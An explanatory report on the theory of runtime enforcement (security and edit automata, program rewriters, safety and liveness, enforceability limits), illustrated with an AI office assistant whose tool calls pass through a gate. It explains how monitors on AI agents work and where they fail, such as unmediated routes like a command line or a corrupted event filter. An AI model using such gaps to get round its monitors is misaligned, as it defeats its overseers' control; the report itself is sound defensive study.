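# Certifying monitors and program rewriters: what runtime enforcement can guarantee for software and AI systems

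## Events, policies, monitors and rewriters

Runtime enforcement is a computer security practice that holds a program to a set of rules while it runs. It suits programs that nobody fully trusts, such as a script inside a web page, a driver from an outside supplier or, more recently, an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. A *monitor* runs alongside the program, examines each action before it takes effect and intervenes if the action would break a rule. A *rewriter* changes the program before it runs so that the result cannot break the rule. A monitor that a rewriter inserts into the program is called an *in-lined reference monitor*. Researchers have worked out fairly exactly what such mechanisms can guarantee, but the guarantees cover only a stated rule and actions the mechanism can observe, and they hold only while certain other components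 work correctly.

### An office assistant and its five policies

An office assistant that runs on a language model might read files, send email and transfer money for its user. Each of these actions is an *event*, meaning that the enforcement mechanism can see it. The sequence of events in one execution is a *trace*, such as reading the calendar, emailing a colleague and then transferring 200 to a supplier. Traces can be infinite, since an assistant that runs as a permanent service has no last step.

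A *policy* is a rule that separates acceptable programs or traces from unacceptable ones. The assistant's employer wants five of them.

| Policy | What it requires | How the assistant would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-then-send rule | No email after reading a confidential file | It opens the salary file, then emails anyone about anything |
| Transfer cap | At most 1,000 a day to any one recipient | It sends a supplier 700 in the morning and 400 in the afternoon |
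| Personal-data rule | No personal data to unapproved addresses | It pastes a customer's home address into an email to an outside marketing firm |
| Confirmation rule | A confirmation eventually follows every payment | It pays an invoice and no confirmation ever comes |
| Secret-file rule | The existence of a secret file makes no difference to behaviour | It answers a question about staffing differently because a file on planned layoffs exists |

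The read-then-send rule comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), where a ban on sending after a file read is the first worked example. The secret-file rule adapts one in Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), where an administrator wants to hide a file from untrusted programs that can list its directory. The five rules need different mechanisms, although they all look like similar one-line restrictions.

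What a mechanism can enforce depends heavily on the choice of events. Hamlen and colleagues separate two often confused reasons why a mechanism may fail to enforce a policy. It may not see the events that matter, in which case no other mechanism with the same view will do better, or it may see them but lack the computing power to prevent the violation. For example, a monitor that sees the address on an email but not the attachment may fail to enforce the personal-data rule for the first reason, and more computing power will not help. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, that the boundary at which a developer places the check determines which operations are visible and which effects the check can block.

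### The reference monitor

The modern idea of a monitor goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine but did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account from writing a program to subvert the operating system.

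Anderson's panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". The panel required that any implementation be tamperproof, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to be sure that their analysis and tests of it are complete.

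The panel's example, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system, fails all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS III itself is treated as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for complete analysis. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

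This report uses *complete mediation* to mean the first two requirements together, that every relevant event passes through the monitor and that nobody can tamper with the monitor. If the office assistant can also send mail from a command line, a monitor on its email tool does not have complete mediation. The third requirement concerns the *trusted computing base*, the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For the assistant, these would include the monitor, the code that routes actions to it and the operating system both run on.

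Anderson noted that the concept assumes the system knows who its users are, physical security and communications are sound, and the hardware works. It also does not specify what the policy should be, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out in discussing high-risk AI actions. For example, a monitor that enforces the transfer cap perfectly will still let a fraudulent invoice for 900 through because the amount is under the cap.

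### From operating systems to AI agents

The kernel, the core of an operating system, was the natural place for the monitor while the kernel was small. *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, by Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, describes how this arrangement stopped working. Windows 2000 had millions of lines of source code, far too many for a minimal trusted computing base. Worse, the kernel was monitoring the wrong events. The Melissa and Love Bug viruses travelled as scripts inside email messages. When a user opened the message, the mail program ran the script with all of that user's privileges, so the script could read the address book and forward itself to everyone in it. The kernel could not intervene because these events took place inside an application.

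Their survey favours moving the monitor into the application by rewriting it. The specification of such an in-lined monitor lists the events to intercept, the information to remember about earlier events, and the code to run at each interception. For the read-then-send rule, the memory is a single bit. The inserted code sets the bit when the program reads a confidential file, and blocks any email while the bit is set. Schneider's security automata generalise this kind of memory. Complete mediation now requires that the program be unable to access the bit or jump around the inserted code.

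For AI agents, the monitor has moved again, to the point where the agent calls a tool. A monitor there is a *gate*, which allows, blocks or replaces each call before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) cites Anderson for the idea and describes the steps. The gate suspends the call, works out the resulting state and checks it against the policy. If the state is acceptable, the tool runs and the new state becomes current. Otherwise, the gate discards the new state and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. Suppose the assistant has sent a supplier 700 today and proposes another 400. The total would be 1,100, so the gate blocks the transfer and the running total stays at 700. A transfer of 300 would still pass. The monitor in *RATION* (2026), a proposal for risk-based access control, keeps such cumulative totals and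 updates them only after an allowed call has run.

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which analyses the trace of an execution, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. An alarm that reports the second transfer a minute after the bank has executed it performs only verification, because it comes too late to block the transfer.

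The main change since 1972 is in who or what is under suspicion. Anderson worried about a hostile programmer. For agents, *VIGIL* (2026) treats as untrusted both the model that chooses the calls and the text that steers it, some of which may come from a stranger's email. The model can propose any call as long as a separate gate decides whether to allow it. This keeps the model, which nobody knows how to verify, out of the trusted computing base for any rule that the gate can decide without the model's help.

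### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two kinds, because they need different proof techniques. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. A safety property need not concern harm. For example, a rule that no file name may contain the letter q is a safety property.

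Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treated a property P as a set of infinite traces, the acceptable ones. (Their traces consist of program states, but events work the same way.) Write σ for an infinite trace and σ[..i] for its first i events. Then P is a safety property if:

> for every σ outside P there is some i such that, for every continuation β, the trace σ[..i]β is also outside P.

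Put plainly, every violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing that follows can repair it. The read-then-send rule qualifies: once the email has gone out, later good conduct does not bring it back. P is a liveness property if:

> for every finite trace α there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

With a liveness property, every finite trace can still be extended to one that satisfies the property. The rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed is of this kind. A payment that has waited a year may still be confirmed tomorrow, so the assistant has not definitely broken the rule at any point. If "eventually" is replaced with "within 24 hours", the rule becomes a safety property, because a missed deadline is a definite event. Schneider notes that, for access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" is likewise not a safety property, whereas a maximum waiting time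 is.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. In "The assistant eventually files its report, and sends no email before it does", the first part is a liveness property and the second is a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those that lie in S but outside P. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite trace had no continuation in L. All its continuations would lie in S but outside P, so removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S as the smallest.

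The secret-file rule does not fit the scheme. A trace may contain a reply about staffing, but whether the secret file influenced that reply depends on what the assistant would have written without the file, which would be a different trace. Schneider therefore defines a policy as a condition on the set of all traces a program can produce, and keeps the word "property" for policies that can be checked one trace at a time.

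### Soundness and transparency

A mechanism is *sound* if nothing it lets through violates the policy, and *transparent* if it preserves the behaviour of programs or traces that already comply. Neither property is enough alone, because a gate that blocks every transfer is sound for the transfer cap but useless, and one that blocks nothing is transparent but doesn't enforce the cap.

Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, at least for safety properties. Forbidding additional traces never violates a safety property, so a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original, even if the stricter policy permits nothing. The hard part is transparency, which often determines whether anyone adopts the mechanism. *Hippocratic Binary Instrumentation* (Sridhar, Wartell and Hamlen, 2013) concerns in-lined monitors for Flash web advertisements. Advertising networks worried about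 malicious ads, yet often refused any protection that modified the ads' code, because a brief fault in a few harmless ads could cost millions of dollars. A monitor that works in most programs can indeed malfunction in an unusual one, such as a program that replaces the system functions the monitor relies on.

Transparency also needs a definition of "the same behaviour". Sridhar and colleagues compare observable events and accept small differences in timing. A step-by-step comparison would always fail, because a program with a monitor inside it takes extra steps and runs slightly slower.

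### Questions that no program can settle

One could instead examine a program before it runs and reject it if it might ever break the rule, but no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever produce a forbidden event. This makes the question undecidable, since a question is *decidable* only if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no, whatever the input. Checking a given finite trace for a forbidden event is decidable because an algorithm can read the whole trace.

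The reason is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a tool could tell, for every program, whether it ever makes a forbidden transfer. For any program M and its input, we could build a second program that runs M internally, with M's outside actions switched off, and makes the forbidden transfer if M stops. The second program breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so the tool would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

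We can still detect violations by running the program on every possible input, a few steps on each in rotation, and inspecting every finite trace. This search eventually finds a forbidden transfer if the program can make one. Otherwise it runs forever, and no amount of searching confirms that the program complies. Computer scientists call a policy *co-recursively enumerable* if a search like this can find any violation in finite time.

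There are ways around this limit. Bounded questions are decidable. To find out whether a program always stops within 100 steps, for example, one need only try the finitely many inputs it could read in that time. An analyst can also test for a stricter property than the one required, which means rejecting some programs that comply. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of guaranteeing that programs stop by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps. A monitor doesn't need to predict what a program will do, because it waits until a forbidden event is about to occur. The limit also applies only to methods that must work for every program, so there may well be a proof that a particular program complies, which a machine can check.

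### Two meanings of "certify"

In this field, *certifying* can mean checking such a proof. In the Flash work of Sridhar and colleagues, a rewriter inserts the monitor into the advertisement, and separate programs then examine the result and accept or reject it. A small trusted program that does this is called a *checker*. If the checker is correct, bugs in the rewriter cannot break the guarantee, so the rewriter is no longer part of the trusted computing base. Sridhar and Hamlen explain that it is better to trust a checker than a rewriter because a checker generates no code, so it is typically smaller and changes less often.

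In the other sense, an institution certifies a product by attesting that it meets a standard. The US Department of Defense did this under its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of the 1980s, known as the "Orange Book". Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* recounts how the criteria were developed. Such a certificate may draw on tests, documents and evaluators' judgement as well as proofs.

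The older literature does not distinguish between the two. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines "certify" as checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism, but does not specify who or what does the checking. Anderson wanted a proof that the abstract model of a system was secure, a demonstration that the implementation matched the model, and an approval for each system in operation. He used "certify" for all three, and in one place glossed it as "be convinced".

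For the office assistant, a machine-checked proof might establish that one version of the gate's code enforces the transfer cap, given certain assumptions about the bank's interface. It would not cover next month's version or the other four rules. An institution could certify the whole product, but its certificate is only as good as the evidence behind it. In 1972, Anderson's panel already distrusted one common kind of evidence, tests by "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems. No known team had failed by then, but the panel observed that when one does, the system's security is unknown, much as it is when a search for violations has not found one yet.

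## Which policies a monitor can enforce

The policies a monitor can enforce depend on how it can respond to an event that would violate them. The simplest monitor can only halt the program, and Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

### Monitors that can only halt

The proof rests on three limits that every halting monitor has.

1. It observes one execution. The policy must therefore come down to a test that each trace passes or fails by itself. This excludes the secret-file rule, for which a monitor can at best enforce something stricter, such as a ban on listing the directory at all.
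2. It has no access to the future. Suppose a trace fails the test now, although some continuation would pass. The program might stop at this very point, and then the failing trace would be the whole execution. The monitor has to halt the program before the trace gets that far, which also cuts off every continuation. So once a finite trace fails, all its continuations must count as failures too.
3. It must act at some definite moment. A monitor that lets one event after another through forever has permitted the infinite trace. Any trace that fails must therefore have a finite beginning that already fails.

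Whenever a trace σ fails, by the third point some finite beginning σ[..i] fails, and by the second point σ[..i]β fails for every continuation β. This is the definition of a safety property, applied to both finite and infinite traces.

The confirmation rule fails at the second step. If the assistant pays an invoice and then stops, the rule is broken, so a halting monitor would have to block every payment, even when a confirmation was on its way. The nearest enforceable rule restricts only the order of events. In Schneider's version, a seller whose customer has paid may do nothing except provide the service. The employer could similarly forbid the assistant to do anything after a payment until the confirmation arrives. That rule is a safety property, but it does not guarantee a confirmation, since the assistant can comply by doing nothing forever.

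Schneider describes enforceable policies with *security automata*, abstract machines that read events one at a time and move between states. Each has a possibly infinite set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the permitted next states for each state and event. If no next state is permitted, the automaton rejects the trace. A monitor simulates the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each event just before the event takes effect.

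The automaton for the read-then-send rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In "no file read", opening a confidential file leads to "file read" and every other event leaves the state unchanged. In "file read", every event except an email leaves the state unchanged, and for an email there is no transition. Here is a short run:

| Proposed event | State before | What the monitor does | State after |
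|---|---|---|---|
| Email the agenda to a colleague | No file read | Allows it | No file read |
| Open the salary file | No file read | Allows it | File read |
| Transfer 200 to a supplier | File read | Allows it | File read |
| Email the supplier | File read | Finds no transition and halts the assistant | None |

The last email never goes out. The monitor also cannot return to its first state, so reading the salary file once blocks all email for the rest of the execution, even an email about lunch. The rule requires this, so an employer who wants to allow harmless emails afterward needs a different rule.

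Larger automata are easier to write with variables, such as the running totals for the transfer cap, than by drawing each state. Separate monitors can enforce the cap and the read-then-send rule, because halting monitors used together enforce exactly the conjunction of their policies.

Schneider observes that an event need not be sent to the automaton if it would leave the automaton's state unchanged. For example, the read-then-send monitor could ignore transfers. The filter that selects which events reach the automaton then becomes part of the trusted computing base, since a program that corrupts the filter can send an email without the monitor checking it.

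Instead of halting the whole assistant over one email, the monitor could refuse the event and let the program try something else, as gates on AI agents do. Schneider argues that this option does not let a monitor enforce any more policies. A monitor that always had to let the program continue would enforce fewer. For example, suppose that nobody may wait more than 50 execution steps for a printer. If the printer is still busy after step 50, any further step breaks the rule, so the program can comply only by stopping.

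### Four conditions on enforceable policies

Schneider's result runs in one direction only: whatever a halting monitor enforces is a safety property, but some safety properties are beyond any monitor. Hamlen and colleagues set out to find the exact boundary. They start from a *detector*, a test D that each trace passes or fails. Write X(M) for the set of traces that a program M can produce, and P(M) for "M satisfies policy P". For every enforceable policy there must be a detector such that:

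> EM1: P(M) holds exactly when D(σ) holds for every σ in X(M).
>
> EM2: if D(σ) holds, then D(σ[..i]) holds for every shorter beginning σ[..i].
>
> EM3: if D(σ) fails, then D(σ[..i]) fails for some finite i.
>
> EM4: an algorithm can decide D(σ) for every finite σ.

The first three conditions restate the steps of Schneider's argument. In 2000, Viswanathan added the fourth, which Schneider had left implicit.

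EM4 excludes unenforceable policies that the first three conditions would allow. In the model of Hamlen and colleagues, a monitor can read the program's text, which appears as the first event of every trace. No monitor can enforce the policy that a program must always halt eventually, but we could define a detector for it that passes a trace if the program in its first event always halts. Every beginning of the trace contains the same first event and gets the same verdict, so EM2 and EM3 hold. Any policy can meet the first three conditions in this way, even the secret-file rule. EM4 excludes the halting policy because no algorithm can compute its detector.

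To satisfy EM4, the office assistant's personal-data rule also needs an algorithm that correctly recognises personal data in every possible email. It needs this even though every breach happens at a definite email, which makes the rule look like an ordinary safety property.

Together, the four conditions define exactly the co-recursively enumerable policies, those for which a search can find any violation in finite time. For a policy that meets the conditions, the search generates the finite traces of M one after another and applies the detector to each. Each test finishes (EM4). If M violates the policy, some trace fails (EM1), and so does some finite prefix of that trace (EM3), which the search eventually reaches. If M complies, no finite trace fails (EM1 and EM2), and the search runs forever.

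For the converse, we take a policy that has such a search and build a detector from the search. A trace of n events passes if the search, applied to the program that produced the trace, is still running after n steps. An infinite trace passes if the search never stops.

- EM4 holds because one can run the search for n steps and look.
- EM2 holds because a search that is still running after n steps was also running after fewer.
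- EM3 holds because a search that stops at all does so after finitely many steps.
- EM1 holds because the search stops for every program that violates the policy and for no other, so only violating programs have traces that fail.

This second construction counts as enforcement under the four conditions, although it would make an odd monitor. It would run the search in the background, one step for each event, and intervene when the search found a violation. By then the program might already have done the damage. Or the program might have done nothing wrong, and the monitor would halt it for what it could have done on some other input.

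### Why the conditions admit too much

Hamlen and colleagues conclude from two kinds of counterexample that the four conditions give only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

In one case, the policy forbids the monitor's own intervention. Suppose a monitor can only end the program, and the policy is that programs must never end. The policy meets all four conditions, since the detector only has to check whether the program is about to end. But when it is, the monitor can only end it, which violates the policy. The same problem arises with a more realistic rule that the assistant must log out of the bank before it stops. If the assistant tries to stop while still logged in, halting it would also break the rule. A monitor with other interventions has the same problem if the policy forbids all of them.

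The other counterexample is about timing. A service lends a resource, such as a block of memory, to untrusted programs. After lending the memory, the service can't take it back or halt the borrower. A program can announce that it has finished with the memory, and the service may then lend the same block to another program. The owner wants to prevent two programs from using the block at once, so a program must never touch the memory again after announcing that it has finished.

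This policy has two detectors. The first rejects a trace when the program announces that it has finished with the memory, if the program could still use the memory later. The monitor could help at that point by suppressing the announcement, but deciding whether the program could use the memory again amounts to solving the halting problem. The second detector rejects a trace only when the program uses the memory after the announcement. An algorithm can check this, but by then the service may have lent the block to a second program, and the monitor cannot stop either program.

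Both detectors approve the same programs, because any program with a trace that fails one also has a trace that fails the other. They therefore define the same policy. That policy meets EM1 to EM4 because of the detector that reacts too late, even though no monitor can prevent the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

The mistake affected claims about real tools. Viswanathan had shown that the monitoring system MaC could enforce every co-recursively enumerable policy. Hamlen and colleagues consider such proofs misleading, because MaC would signal a violation of a policy like the memory one only after it had happened. They correct the class by also requiring that a program rewriter could enforce the policy, which makes the monitor's interventions subject to the policy too.

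### Monitors that hold events back

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce policies that are not safety properties. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can suppress events and insert new ones, which they call *edit automata*. At each step, an edit automaton reads the program's next event and either inserts an event ahead of it or removes it from the stream. It can allow an event by inserting a copy and removing the original, and it can halt the program by removing every event from then on.

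As a baseline, Ligatti and colleagues found that a halting monitor that must leave every compliant trace unchanged enforces exactly the safety properties that accept the empty trace and that an algorithm can check on finite traces. The counterexamples above don't contradict this result because they rest on different assumptions. In Ligatti and colleagues' model, the monitor can stop any event, and ending a program is not itself an event, so neither the logout problem nor the memory problem can arise.

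An edit automaton gets its extra power from suppressing a series of events while the program carries on as if they had taken effect, then releasing them once it is clear that the series complies. Databases use the same idea for transactions, which take effect as a whole or not at all.

For example, suppose that under the confirmation rule the assistant tries to pay a printing firm 300 and then reads the calendar. The monitor holds back both the payment and the calendar reading, because events have to come out in their original order. When a confirmation arrives, the whole sequence complies with the rule, so the monitor releases all three events. If no confirmation comes, the monitor never releases the payment, and the visible trace ends just before it. The mechanism is sound because it never releases an unconfirmed payment, and transparent because it does release a confirmed one.

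Ligatti and colleagues show that this technique works for every *infinite renewal property* that accepts the empty trace and that an algorithm can check on finite traces. P is an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite trace σ:

> σ is in P exactly when infinitely many finite beginnings of σ are in P.

On a compliant infinite trace, the monitor empties its buffer infinitely often, so every event is eventually output. On a non-compliant one, it empties the buffer only finitely often, and the output stops at the longest compliant prefix. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property. So are some liveness properties, such as the rule that an execution that does anything must eventually perform an audit, and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. Edit automata can also enforce a few policies outside the class, though Ligatti and colleagues think this adds little.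 If only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can output that continuation regardless of what the program does.

If every execution ended, an edit automaton could enforce any property that an algorithm can check, by holding all the program's actions until the end and then releasing or discarding them. This result depends on the model's assumption that the monitor can delay actions that long.

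Buffering can fail even with that freedom. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always starts a new payment before the last one has cleared:

> pay A, pay B, confirm A, pay C, confirm B, pay D, confirm C, ...

Every payment here is confirmed, but after the first event there is always a payment outstanding. The buffer therefore never empties, and the monitor never releases any of the actions, even though they fully comply with the rule. Ligatti and colleagues give this pattern for programs that open and close several resources, and it applies directly to payments. The rule is therefore not an infinite renewal property. If the order of unrelated payments did not matter, the monitor could avoid this problem by releasing each payment together with its own confirmation.

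A more serious problem is that the monitor cannot hold a real payment until the supplier confirms it. The supplier confirms only money that has arrived, so the confirmation would never come and the monitor would block every payment the assistant tries to make. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and illustrate it with email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it.

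If payments take effect at once, the monitor must allow or block each one before a confirmation can arrive. Allowing the payment is unsound because the confirmation may never come, and blocking it is not transparent because the confirmation might have come. Ray (2026) uses this rule in *What Can Be Enforced?* to show that gates on AI agents are strictly weaker than edit automata.

### Events that a monitor can only observe

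An employer might add a 24-hour deadline to the confirmation rule, which makes it a safety property. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because the rule is broken when the clock reaches the deadline, and the monitor cannot stop the clock. Schneider had already noticed this problem with limits on waiting times. A monitor cannot enforce a limit measured in seconds, but it can enforce one measured in execution steps by halting the program, since a halted program takes no more steps.

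*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, divides events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and *only observable* ones, which it can record but not prevent. The paper's examples of only observable events include clock ticks and administrative actions, such as giving a user a new role, which most monitors inside a larger system cannot block.

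Their condition for enforceability is a modified definition of safety. Let O be the set of only observable events and U the set of traces that can actually occur, for example those in which time never stops. Then a policy P is enforceable if and only if it meets three requirements:

> (1) for every σ in U but outside P, there is some i such that σ[..i] does not end in an event from O and no continuation β puts σ[..i]β in both P and U;
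>
> (2) an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of some trace in both P and U;
>
> (3) the empty trace is in P.

The new clause about O in the first requirement means that every violation must become irreparable at an event the monitor could have stopped. The theorem also assumes that an algorithm can recognise the finite traces in U. Under that assumption, the three requirements are necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's condition was only necessary.

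Basin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two similar policies. In both, the monitor receives a tick whenever a unit of time passes. One policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent failures or ticks, but it can prevent logins. Since every violation ends in a login, it can enforce the policy by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed. The other policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks follow a request without a delivery, the trace still complies because the delivery could come before the next tick. If the next event is a fourth tick, it violates the policy, and the monitor cannot prevent it.

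The 24-hour confirmation rule resembles the delivery policy, but the employer can make it resemble the login policy by forbidding new payments while any confirmation is more than 24 hours overdue. Every violation of the revised rule ends in a payment, which the monitor can block. The transfer cap is enforceable for the same reason, even though it depends on the date.

Whether a rule is enforceable can depend as much on which events the monitor controls as on how the rule is worded. A monitor that can see file reads but not stop them can still enforce the read-then-send rule if it can stop email. If it can stop only the reads, it cannot enforce the rule as written and would have to ban confidential reads altogether.

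A less obvious case from the same paper is a policy that requires the system, after any failure, to undo its steps in reverse order before it continues. A monitor can enforce this policy if it can prevent every event, including failures. If it can only observe failures, it cannot enforce the policy, because a second failure during the undoing breaks it.

Given a policy written as a finite-state automaton, an algorithm can determine whether a monitor for it exists and, if so, construct one. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means that the algorithm needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the automaton, and that the problem is as hard as any solvable within such a limit. For policies written in a logic with explicit time limits, the memory needed can grow exponentially. For pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack and can express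 the undo policy, the question is undecidable, but a person can still settle it for a particular policy, as Basin and colleagues do for the undo policy.

Basin's monitors can only stop events, while edit automata can also insert them. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) combines the two approaches by sorting events into four kinds. A monitor can insert and suppress controllable events, only insert insertable events, only suppress suppressible events, and do neither with observable events. This definition of "controllable" is narrower than Basin's. Schneider's model treats all events as suppressible, and Ligatti and colleagues' model treats them all as controllable.

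Under this scheme, buffering can work only if every event the monitor holds back is controllable in the narrow sense, since the monitor has to remove the event and later put it back. Khoury and Hallé class sending an email as suppressible only. A monitor can therefore block an email under the read-then-send rule, but it cannot enforce a policy that depends on holding an email and sending it later.

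### Monitors with little memory

A security automaton may have infinitely many states and so can remember everything that has happened. In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) asked which policies a monitor can still enforce if it remembers less. His shallow history automata record only which events have occurred, not their order or how often each occurred.

That is enough for the read-then-send rule, which depends only on whether the assistant has opened a confidential file, but not for the transfer cap. Suppose the assistant sends a supplier 400 at a time. The set contains the same single item, "400 to this supplier", after one transfer or two. Another 400 would bring the total to 800 after one transfer, which is within the limit, but to 1,200 after two, which is over it. The monitor cannot tell these cases apart, so it must either block a permitted transfer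 or allow a forbidden one.

As Hamlen and colleagues explain, each restriction on a monitor's memory defines a class of enforceable policies, and these classes form a lattice, an ordering in which some classes contain others. The lowest class, for monitors with no memory, contains the policies that ban a fixed set of events, such as emails to a blocked address. The highest class, for monitors that can tell any two histories apart, contains every policy allowed by EM1 to EM3. Fong assumes that every execution is finite and puts no limit on the monitor's computing power, so his classes cannot be compared directly with the co-recursively enumerable policies.

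Schneider did not expect memory to be much of an obstacle in practice. He described a safety property that needs ever more memory, which is that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, but the policies used in real systems seemed to need very little. To enforce the transfer cap, for example, the monitor needs one running total for each recipient the assistant has paid that day, and it can delete all the totals at midnight.

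## Which policies a program rewriter can enforce

A monitor intervenes while a program runs, whereas a rewriter can change any part of the program beforehand, including parts that might never have violated the policy. This lets a rewriter enforce some policies that no monitor can, such as the secret-file rule.

### Two conditions on a rewriter

Hamlen and colleagues treat a rewriter as an algorithm R that takes any program M and returns a new program R(M) in finite time. It enforces a policy P if, for every M:

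> RW1: P(R(M)) holds.
>
> RW2: if P(M) holds, then M ≈ R(M).

RW1 is soundness, which requires every rewritten program to comply with the policy. RW2 is transparency, which requires a program that already complied to be equivalent to its rewritten form. The analyst must choose the equivalence relation ≈. Two programs are equivalent if they produce equivalent traces on every input.

RW2 requires the rewriter to preserve a program's behaviour only if the program complies on every input. If a program breaks the rule on a single input, the rewriter may replace it with one that prints an error message and stops. This guarantee is weak for the office assistant, because a language model that can propose any call will probably break the read-then-send rule on some input. RW2 then doesn't require the rewriter to preserve any of the assistant's behaviour, even in runs where it would have followed the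 rule.

*Security Policy Enforcement by Automated Program-Rewriting* (Hamlen, 2006) uses "enforce" only for mechanisms that permit everything acceptable and prevent everything else. A mechanism that blocks too much therefore enforces a policy stricter than the one intended, and identifying that policy shows what users lose. For example, the ban on directory listings hides the secret file, but it enforces the stricter policy "no listings".

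### How much depends on the notion of equivalence

If two programs count as equivalent only when their text is identical, inserting a single check into a compliant program breaks RW2. A rewriter can satisfy RW2 by returning the same harmless program every time if all programs count as equivalent. To exclude such cases, Hamlen and colleagues consider only detectors that are *consistent* with the chosen equivalence relation, meaning that they give equivalent traces the same verdict.

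Useful relations lie between these extremes. A common one is that two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output on every input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, which sounds like a drawback but is in fact what makes rewriting worthwhile. If an algorithm could decide equivalence, rewriting would enforce nothing that *static analysis* could not. (A static analysis examines a program before it runs and, in finite time, accepts it if it complies and rejects it if not.)

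To prove this, take a policy that has a consistent detector and that some rewriter R enforces. Given a program M, compute R(M) and check whether M ≈ R(M).

- If they are not equivalent, M violates the policy, because RW2 would otherwise have made them equivalent.
- If they are equivalent, M complies. By RW1, every trace of R(M) passes the detector. On each input, M produces a trace equivalent to that of R(M), so by consistency M's trace passes too.

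Both steps finish, so together they decide the policy. One could then skip the rewriting, run the programs that comply and reject the rest.

A rewriter can enforce any policy that static analysis can, as long as at least one program satisfies the policy. The rewriter runs the analysis, returns compliant programs unchanged and replaces all others with a fixed compliant program.

Rewriting can enforce more policies when program equivalence is undecidable. For example, no static analysis can decide exactly which programs obey a ban on writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. But a rewriter can enforce the ban by inserting an in-lined monitor. Before each step, this code simulates the next step for every input symbol the program might read, and stops the program if any of them would lead to a forbidden write. It never stops a compliant program, because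 a compliant program doesn't write to the boot sector on any possible input.

Real tools seldom state their equivalence relation. Hamlen and colleagues observed that the rewriters of their day, such as Naccio for Java programs, relied on very complex and mostly unstated relations. Unless the relation is stated, nobody can say precisely which policies the tool enforces.

### Hiding a secret file

The rewriter enforces the secret-file rule by changing the program so that every directory listing the program receives omits the file. The rewritten program cannot react to the file, as RW1 requires, and a program that would have ignored the file anyway keeps its behaviour, as RW2 requires. No algorithm can decide whether a program obeys the rule, but the rewriter can still enforce it because it doesn't need to know whether the original program did.

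The monitors that Hamlen and colleagues study can enforce a policy only if a search can find any violation in finite time. No such search exists for this policy, because it would have to establish that a program behaves differently with and without the file, which is as hard as establishing that two arbitrary programs are not equivalent. One run may produce its next output while the other produces nothing, and we cannot tell after any finite wait whether the second run is stuck or just slow.

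The monitor also cannot solve this problem by running a second copy of the program with the file hidden and comparing the two runs. Hamlen and colleagues explain that two runs can be equivalent without matching step for step, so the monitor might have to pause one for an unlimited time while it waits for the other.

These limits apply to monitors that intervene only when they detect a violation. A gate that removed the file from every listing the office assistant receives would work much like the rewriter, because it would act regardless of what the assistant was going to do with the listing.

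Either way, the listing must be the only way the program can learn of the file. If the assistant can also search the disk by keyword, or reads an email that mentions the layoffs file, its answers may still depend on the file. The mechanism needs complete mediation over information as well as actions, and an office has many more routes for information than for payments.

### A policy that no rewriter can enforce

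One policy requires a program to halt on at least one input. If two programs are equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, a rewriter that made every program halt on the input 0 would violate RW2, because some compliant programs run forever on 0 and halt on another input.

Hamlen and colleagues prove that no other method works either. Suppose that a rewriter R did enforce the policy. Then we could find out whether any given program M halts on some input:

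1. Build a program N that reads a number i and an input x, and runs M on x for i steps. If M has halted by then, N halts. Otherwise N loops forever. N therefore halts on some input exactly when M does.
2. Compute R(N). By RW1 it halts on at least one input, so we can find one by trying all inputs for more and more steps. Call it (j, y).
3. Run M on y for j steps. If M halts, the answer is yes. If it does not, then N loops on (j, y) while R(N) halts there, so the two are not equivalent. By RW2, N violates the policy, and the answer is no.

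This procedure would always finish with the right answer. Since the question is undecidable, R cannot exist.

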